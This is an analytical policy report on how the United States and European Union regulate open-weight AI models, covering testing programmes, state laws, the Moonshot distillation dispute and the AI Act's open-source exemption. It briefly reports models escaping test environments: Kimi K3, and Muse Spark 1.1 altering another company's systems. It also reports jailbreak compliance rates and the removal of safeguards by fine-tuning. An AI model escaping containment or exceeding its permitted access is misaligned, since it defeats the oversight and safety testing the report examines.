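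Companies' interests can also produce the pattern predicted for states. A company that is behind gives its model away to win users, then charges once it has something people will pay for. Meta had published Llama for years but kept Muse Spark closed after internal safety reviews, and Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. The American government did not order Meta to do this, so a similar decision by a Chinese company does not necessarily mean that Beijing is responsible.

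Governments still decide what companies may do. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it must have considered the risks acceptable. The inference is reasonable, but a government may also allow a release because it hasn't made up its mind or because its ministries disagree. The eight aims explain laws, subsidies and prohibitions better than they explain why a particular company published a particular model.

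### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Governments and companies tend to describe their aims in the most respectable terms. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. She still believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of these safety views are sincere. Supporters of open weights have mixed motives too. Lawfare questions how genuine some governments' efforts to build their own AI are.

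The timing of a restriction doesn't show whether a government fears misuse or wants to protect its lead, because open models became cheaper and more dangerous over the same period. The wording of the rule is often better evidence. A government worried about misuse should restrict any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests, whoever made it, while one protecting its lead would care more about how a model ranks and who receives it. The Straits Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure when explaining the October draft. But the draft's top-ten threshold fits the aim of protecting a lead better, since a model ranked eleventh can still be dangerous. Shivam notes that foreigners could still use the models through apps and APIs. This is consistent with either motive, because the company keeps the weights away from rivals and can also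 block abusers.

What a government attaches to the models it promotes can be evidence that it wants foreign influence. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in Africa, according to the Tony Blair Institute, but this would be evidence of a state's motive only if the state had arranged or paid for it. A government that wants sovereign AI should be willing to use a good foreign open model. If it buys only from domestic companies, even when their models are closed, it probably cares more about supporting its own industry.

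How governments treat open developers favourably also indicates what they want. A government that wanted public accountability would require training data and test results in return. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, says innovation and research are the main reason for the exemption in the EU's AI Act, and argues that its vague definition encourages "openish" systems. The American plan of July 2025, as quoted in Takshashila Institution's *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* (2025), likewise emphasises start-ups, organisations with sensitive data and academic research.

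Motives are easiest to tell apart when they call for different decisions. If a government or company opposes a cheap foreign model that tests show to be harmless, it is probably protecting sales. If a government stops its own leading company from publishing a dangerous model, it may be worried about misuse or about losing its lead. Misuse is the more likely concern if the government also requires strict safeguards on the hosted version, since these would do much more to prevent misuse than to protect the lead.

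## How the United States treats open models

American companies need no federal permission to publish a model's weights. In the summer of 2026, the government intervened far more in the release of closed models than of open ones. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June removed two Anthropic models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government has meanwhile encouraged American developers of open models and threatened Chinese ones.

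### From monitoring to promotion

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* summarises NTIA's recommendation as monitoring the evidence over immediate restriction. NTIA thought the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor ruled out future ones. It wanted the government to collect evidence on what the models could do, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to restrict some weights if a model crossed those thresholds.

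This approach depends on the marginal risk of each release, so it needs an agency that can measure that risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, now does some of this measurement, including for Kimi K3. NTIA left the thresholds for others to set.

In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Its *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, let developers choose between open and closed release and promised open models a "supportive environment". It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and asked NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models. The plan argued that open models could become global standards in some fields, which gave them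 "geostrategic value". It told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and official talking points.

Both documents left developers free to publish, but for different reasons. NTIA lacked evidence of harm, so better evidence could change its conclusion. The Action Plan mainly cited the benefit to American innovation and influence, and that benefit grows as open models improve, even if they also become more dangerous.

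### Voluntary testing for closed models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities prompted the administration to act. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The agencies also help choose which partners get the model next, according to Tom's Hardware. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

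A threshold based on hacking ability could have included open-weight models, but the detailed framework that officials presented to AI companies at the White House on 4 August excluded them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) cited sources who confirmed it but said officials were considering whether to include open models later.

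The White House has kept the text secret, but several news organisations have reported the exclusion, citing unnamed sources. Their reports leave it unclear whether foreign models are also excluded. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by American companies, while other reports describe one for open models in general. The difference matters little in practice, because Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer for review. A lobbyist quoted in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

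The administration has given no public reason for the exclusion. One possible reason is lobbying by Nvidia, which sells chips and publishes open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries in the week before the White House meeting, according to Mitchell. The timing is consistent with lobbying, but no available account connects those meetings to the exclusion. Another possible reason is that the programme releases models in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone, and a developer cannot control who gets access once the weights are public. This reason is only partly convincing, because the government could still test a model before its weights are published. The exclusion also fits the support for open models that the Action Plan promised a year earlier.

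American open developers benefit somewhat from being excluded from the government's review programme for closed models, because the programme is less voluntary than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export-control order against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration had approved it in July. However, Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source laboratories feared that if the government reviews only closed models, customers may come to see those models as officially approved and the others as a risk.

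### The case for testing open models too

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest argument against the exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason why publishing weights should excuse a developer from a safety review. Closed models caused the worst incidents of the summer, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. But cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

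MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported definition, that version would avoid the review that applied to closed models of similar ability, even though Meta would be less able to correct it later.

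A review of an open model can measure what the model is able to do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. This is one reply to the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it. His reply is weaker, because the provider of a closed model can often notice such attempts and stop them.

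MacCarthy accepts that a review needs consequences and would outlaw models that fail it. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. He answers that most people get large models from Hugging Face or rent them from cloud companies, and American law can reach both. He adds that governments ban many things that determined criminals can still obtain. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of ordinary businesses, but it would do less against the well-resourced attackers who worry security agencies most, since they can store and run their own copies.

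The argument is therefore strongest for American open models, which the government could test before anyone has a copy. For Chinese models, MacCarthy proposes making a safety review a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States. He thinks this would also give the US government something to bargain with in talks with the Chinese government.

Extending the present programme would also extend its secrecy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and allow court challenges whenever the executive restricts a model, open or closed. Without these protections, an official could delay a model's release for political reasons without anyone outside knowing.

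### California and New York

States have written binding rules, while Congress has so far produced mostly proposals. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some of these state laws.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test the model, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

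Developers of open models objected most to being held responsible for what other people did with a model. A developer had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not pose an unreasonable risk either. The original developer stayed responsible for a copy unless somebody spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it, and removing safeguards costs far less than that. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the opponents. Critics argued that companies would stop publishing their best weights to avoid being sued, and that start-ups and universities would lose the models they relied on. Early drafts also seemed to require a developer to shut down copies it no longer held, but legislators limited that duty to copies under the developer's control.

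Supporters answered that the bill affected only very expensive models and required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. The disagreement was about who should be responsible for a danger that nobody can control after release. The bill assigned that responsibility to the developer, the last party able to prevent the release. That would have made companies more cautious, but it could also have discouraged releases whose benefits outweighed their risks.

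Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous, and did not account for whether people used a model in risky settings. Open weights were not his main reason.

California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

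| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Developers with the fullest duties | All developers of such models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plan, tests, outside audit, ability to shut down | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Published safety framework |
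| Care for copies altered by others | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |

SB 53 treats publishing weights as a form of deployment, so an open release brings the same reporting duties as a closed one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The duty to protect weights from theft applies only to unreleased weights, so it does not conflict with open release. The law also does not count dangerous information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is close to a marginal risk test, except that such a test would also consider what other AI models already provide.

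The threshold may exclude the most capable open models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token of training text. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active weights, so its developer, Moonshot, would need to train it on roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot trained its earlier K2 on 15.5 trillion. Moonshot has not described K3's training data, and later rounds of training would add to the total, but K3 could well be below the threshold even though it was the strongest open-weight model when it was released. A compute threshold gives less warning when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

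Neither law requires a developer to describe its training data in detail. A separate California law, AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians, including free ones. Together, these laws require information about how a developer made and tested a model that published weights do not provide.

### The accusation against Moonshot

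Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had run a large, covert operation to distil Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on its answers. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips through data centres in Thailand, ComplexDiscovery reports. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the same day that the government might impose sanctions or place Chinese firms on the Entity List, which limits exports to them.

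A Moonshot executive had denied earlier accusations of distillation and credited K3's gains to its design. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's claims unfounded. Several AI researchers told CNN that Fable had been public too briefly before K3 was finished to allow distillation on the alleged scale. The June export order had shortened that period further. Distillation on a smaller scale could still have contributed to K3.

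K3's weights can't show whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, because they do not record which text K3 was trained on. A similar style is not proof either, since a model can pick it up by training on another model's answers from public websites. Anthropic's records of accounts and payments or Moonshot's training data would be better evidence, but neither is public. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. That warning supports the general complaint more than the specific one about K3.

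### The letter and Amodei's reply

The threats alarmed American companies that build on Chinese models. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, nearly 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association asked the administration not to ban these models, because a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few large American suppliers. Two days later Huang published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" with 25 signatories. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists more than 250, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

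The letter argues that open models let organisations choose the right model for each job and keep control of their data, and that customers benefit from competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. On safety, it admits that nobody can recall released weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. It adds that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a failure in one could affect many users. The letter asks the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". It defends distillation as a normal technique and wants targeted legal remedies when a company uses it unlawfully.

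Most signatories stood to gain, including the chip and cloud companies, Meta and Mistral, which publish weights, and venture capital firms that invest in start-ups unable to afford the best closed models. Some signatories were also customers of the Chinese developers. DoorDash, for instance, uses Kimi for some internal tasks, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. Google and OpenAI signed after the first version came out, although both earn much of their AI income from closed models. They also publish smaller open models, and the letter contained no request that they publish their best ones.

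Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that its two main rivals also depend on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not address either of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing them. The second is misuse by criminals or terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American companies.

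Amodei proposed three other measures. He said the United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end smuggling. He also wanted it to act against large-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones even with fewer chips. Finally, he said every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation on testing, because biological weapons threaten it too.

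Anthropic has an obvious interest in chip controls, which make it harder for Chinese rivals to train better models, and in action against distillation, which protects what Anthropic sells. Compulsory tests would probably burden open developers more than closed ones, because open developers can't correct a model after release. But Amodei rejected the ban, even though it would have removed competitors from his home market more directly than anything he proposed.

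The letter and Amodei's reply agree on more than the public quarrel suggested, including targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagree about when the government should act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests for dangerous abilities before anyone has been harmed. He doubts that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a virus but a vaccine campaign takes years. Amodei has the better argument about timing, because by the time harm is demonstrated, nobody can recall an open-weight model. But the signatories are right that officials could use vague fears to exclude cheaper competitors. A published threshold that applies to every model, regardless of who made it, would address both concerns.

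### Proposals to support American open models

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152. According to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department find out what stops people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those obstacles. The department would also assess whether models from "foreign adversaries" put personal data or supply chains at risk, censor content, lack strong safeguards or could help people with weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models' cost, ability and use with those of American ones.

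A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026. There appear to have been no further votes on it by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it.

The bill would produce useful information, since few companies can test a model for censorship or planted faults themselves. But it requires the risk assessment only for foreign models, so a customer would learn less from the comparison about whether an American open model had weak safeguards. The bill also defines a qualified open model by who developed and released it, so an American developer could receive help without publishing its training data.

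The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving AI companies legal protection for cooperating on safety, theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading AI companies say antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, makes them reluctant to share information about threats. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly.

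Regular releases matter because businesses want to know that a better version will follow. American companies have released open models irregularly, while Chinese companies have kept releasing them. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese ones had a permissive Apache or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones.

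The Manhattan Institute also cites a 2025 CAISI test in which the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models. So safety seems to depend on the developer's choices as well as on openness, at least when nobody has removed the model's safeguards.

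For the bargain to work, the models have to be good enough to draw users from Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so good that they hurt the companies' own sales. The Manhattan Institute admits that this range is narrow. It may narrow further as Chinese open models improve, because an American model that can compete with them will also have more dangerous abilities. The companies also might not need the bargain, because they would get much of what they want without publishing anything if antitrust officials clarified that sharing information on security threats is lawful. Still, the proposal ties support for open models to independent testing, which neither the Action Plan nor the Evans bill does.

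### What Washington had done by December 2026

The United States had not imposed the threatened sanctions by mid-November. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November, says officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. There was no general ban on American businesses using their models.

In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The security case is stronger for removing DeepSeek's app than for removing a downloaded copy of the model, because the app sends data to a Chinese company, while a copy running on a government computer does not have to send data anywhere.

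The administration was also considering a rule that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources said that officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, one of the likely targets, replied that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American hosts that keep its data separate. A statement that a company "uses Chinese AI" would omit these details, so customers would learn more if companies also had to say who runs the model and who receives the data.

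*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List. These measures may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

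Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. Stricter state rules would stay in place, including the disclosure duties that apply to developers of both open and closed models.

### Motives and transparency

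Competition with China explains federal policy on open models better than fear of misuse does. A government mainly worried about misuse would have tested open models first, because nobody can withdraw them after release. The difficulty of testing Chinese models cannot explain why American ones were exempt from testing too. The Evans bill also distinguishes models by nationality, and the proposed disclosure rule would apply to Chinese models but not American ones, regardless of how dangerous they are.

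Officials do worry about misuse. The June order followed Mythos and its hacking abilities, and CAISI tested K3 for similar abilities. The administration is divided, as some officials threaten Chinese developers while others protect the businesses that use those developers' models. Industry lobbying probably helped prevent restrictions, but the Action Plan already favoured open models a year before the July letter.

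The federal programme involves little transparency. The government does not publish its testing framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither officials nor companies have to release the results or even say who took part. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) found that the framework also has no public standard for reporting incidents. The voluntary accord that Trump and several technology companies signed that month adds outside auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement also calls for companies to monitor their models during training and deployment, but developers of open-weight models can't monitor copies that other people run.

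No federal measure requires developers of open models to disclose their training data or safety tests in return for support, although officials and companies often praise these models for their transparency. Laws in California and New York come closer to requiring useful disclosure. Both states make large developers explain how they manage the most serious risks, whether or not they publish the model's weights.

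## How the European Union treats open models

The European Union regulates open and closed models under one law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model is among the most capable. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

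The AI Act regulates models and systems separately, with an open-source exception for each. A model is roughly what a developer uploads to Hugging Face, and a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot.

### The exception for systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists them as high-risk systems, systems with uses that Article 5 prohibits, and systems covered by Article 50, which sets disclosure rules. For example, chatbots must identify themselves as machines and deepfakes must be labelled, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

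These exceptions leave little of the exemption in place. As Kazeeva explains, the Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. Open-source systems lose their exemption at the upper three levels, and at the lowest level the Act requires very little of anyone. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

On 2 December 2026, the Act began to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An open-source licence doesn't exempt these systems. The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

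### What developers of open models still have to do

The exemption for models is more useful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or generate images or video from text.

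The Act places duties on the "provider", usually the developer that first offers the model in the EU. A free download counts as an offer. If a company uploads its model to somebody else's website, the company, not the website, is the provider.

| Duty | Closed model, or open weights with a restrictive licence | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
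| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

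Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties, and Article 54(6) lifts the third. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires the copyright policy to include a way to identify and respect works whose owners have reserved their rights against data mining. The training summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

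These two duties remain because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. *Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, gives this reason almost explicitly. The Act therefore reflects much of the difference between open weights and transparency.

### Why the exemption ends for systemic-risk models

A systemic-risk model is one with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the provider learns that it will.

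The open-source exemption then ends, because a powerful model can cause harm even if it is open. Openness justifies requiring fewer documents, but the duty to assess how the model could be misused still applies.

The threshold is a presumption, so a provider can contest it. According to the European Commission, the usual way is to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence and meet all the duties while the Commission decides. The provider can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe. This rule is especially sensible for open weights, because other people can remove those safeguards.

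The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. That could favour open models, which usually come out some months after closed models of similar ability. A developer might persuade the Commission that its model is too far behind to count, even if the model is more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. This would be defensible if similar models were already in circulation, but harder to defend if the more advanced models were all closed, because the new release would be the first model at its level of ability without a provider's safeguards.

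Training compute can also understate what a model can do. When a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, it must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A model distilled this way could therefore stay below 10^25 FLOP and still be nearly as capable as a model far above that threshold. The Commission can still designate it as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to notice the model first.

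### Which licences qualify

For the exemption to apply, the licence must let anyone obtain the model, use it, modify it and pass it on. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It rejects those that

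- allow only research or non-commercial use;
- forbid people to redistribute the model;
- impose extra conditions above a certain number of users;
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for instance, would fail because larger hosting companies need a separate agreement. In other respects the Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires a licence to permit use for any purpose. The Commission allows a licence to exclude uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. Developers may also verify who downloads the model, but this would be a weak safeguard because anyone who passes the check must have the right to share the file with others.

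A developer that charges for a model loses the exemption. The rule is harder to apply to companies that give a model away and earn money from something related to it. Under Recital 103 of the AI Act, a developer can lose the exemption by making money through technical support or a software platform. Read literally, this would exclude most companies that publish open models. The European Commission's guidelines are less strict, and allow a developer to sell support, extra tools or a premium version if buying them is optional and the model remains free. The developer loses the exemption if users can't run the model without the paid service, if commercial users have to pay while academics don't, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website and users have to pay or see advertisements there.

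The Commission treats the collection of users' personal data like a payment, unless the developer needs the data only for security. Sales between very small companies don't count as monetisation.

### When somebody else changes the model

The European Commission says that someone who fine-tunes an open model becomes its provider only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning compute equal to a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

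The Commission acknowledges that hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will use a third of the compute that went into training the original. Those who do must document only their own changes and the data they added, unless the original was a systemic-risk model, in which case they take on all the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission's one-third compute threshold protects small companies that adapt open models, but compute is a poor measure of changes in risk. Removing a model's refusals, for example, can increase the risk considerably while using far less compute than the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still use its broader wording about systemic risk to treat people who make such changes as providers. But anonymous people who publish models without safeguards are unlikely to write a risk assessment, even if a guideline classes them as providers.

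### A fully open model and a Mistral model

The first of two examples is a fully open model like Ai2's OLMo. Suppose it has 32 billion weights and the developer trained it on six trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight for each token, training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is above the 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model but only about an eighth of the systemic-risk threshold.

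A developer that releases the model free of charge under a permissive licence is exempt from both documentation duties. An American institute like Ai2 also doesn't need a representative in the EU. It still has to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, even though anyone can read the data. A non-profit might be exempt from these duties too, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", but the Commission would have to judge that case by case. Someone who modified the model would become a provider after using roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train all its weights on another two trillion tokens.

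Mistral publishes some of its models and keeps others closed, so its obligations depend on the release. Suppose a 2026 Mistral model uses 60 billion weights at each step and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the Apache licence, this model would have the same exemption as the fully open one, although nobody outside Mistral could see the training text. Mistral could also sell access through its own API without losing the exemption, as long as the model remained free to download. If Mistral instead required large companies to buy a licence, it would have to give full documentation to the authorities and its business customers.

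With another ten trillion tokens of training, the total would be 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the threshold. Mistral would then have every duty in the table, whatever the model's licence. It could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that its models trail the leading American and Chinese ones. They are 6 to 12 months behind on standard benchmarks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

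A fixed threshold lets a developer calculate its duties before training starts, but risk does not jump at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the extra ten trillion tokens would not make the model 50% more dangerous. The Commission accepts compute estimates with a margin of error of up to 30%, which is enough to put this Mistral model on either side of the threshold.

### Whether openness can replace the paperwork

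The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. The first is that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and the second is that a model "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency" if its weights, architecture and information on its use are public. The second reason is convincing for only some of the duties that the Act lifts.

The case for the exemption is most convincing for the information that developers owe to companies building on the model. These companies need to know what the model can do, where it fails and how to connect it to their own software. A developer that wants the exemption has to publish much of this anyway. Customers can also run the weights on their own tasks, and they often learn more from this than from a document.

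The documentation for the authorities covers how the developer trained and tested the model, along with the test results. The AI Office can test published weights itself, but it can't tell from them which dangers the developer looked for, or whether it found a serious fault and released the model anyway. So a developer can publish the weights under a permissive licence, keep no record of its safety tests for the authorities, and still qualify for the exemption. The Commission could ask for information later, since Article 53 requires every provider to cooperate, but it might ask for a document that the developer never had to write.

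The Act requires developers based outside the EU to have a representative there to help them comply. Openness is even less of a substitute for a representative, because officials can't learn whom to contact from published weights. Exempting open developers from this requirement mainly saves them money, and it weakens supervision of the foreign ones that are hardest to reach.

The developer can also withhold the training data and publish only the summary. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition of open source minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires much more, so a model can be open source under EU law but fail the standard most of the open-source community uses.

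This is the basis for the criticism that the Act rewards misleading labels, which Kazeeva made of the exception for systems. She also argues that the Act undermines the open-source community and discourages people from maintaining projects in Europe. A stricter definition would address the first complaint but worsen the second, because fewer projects would get relief. The complaints are consistent if the Act gives too little relief to developers who publish everything and too much to those who publish only the weights.

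Under the Commission's guidelines, a model no longer qualifies for the exemption if its licence has user limits, even if the company calls it "open". The guidelines don't address missing training data, so a developer that publishes only a summary of its data gets the same relief as one that publishes the whole set.

The defence of the EU's exemption for open models is that it is small. Developers must still comply with the copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data, and the most capable models don't qualify, so a company gains little by misleadingly calling its model open. University groups and small companies may not have a lawyer to write documentation, and some might stop publishing models if they needed one. Requiring developers to release their full training data to qualify would also exclude those who can't lawfully share it.

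These are good reasons to keep the exemption for the data, but weaker reasons to keep it for the test results, which a developer can usually publish without breaching anyone's privacy or copyright. The Act could keep the relief for small developers and require a short public account of testing in return. This would take little extra work for a developer that had already done the tests, and it would provide information that can't be obtained from the weights.

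### What the Code of Practice asks

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how developers can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the University of Turku, and published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

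Developers that don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For developers that sign, the Commission mostly checks whether they keep to the Code.

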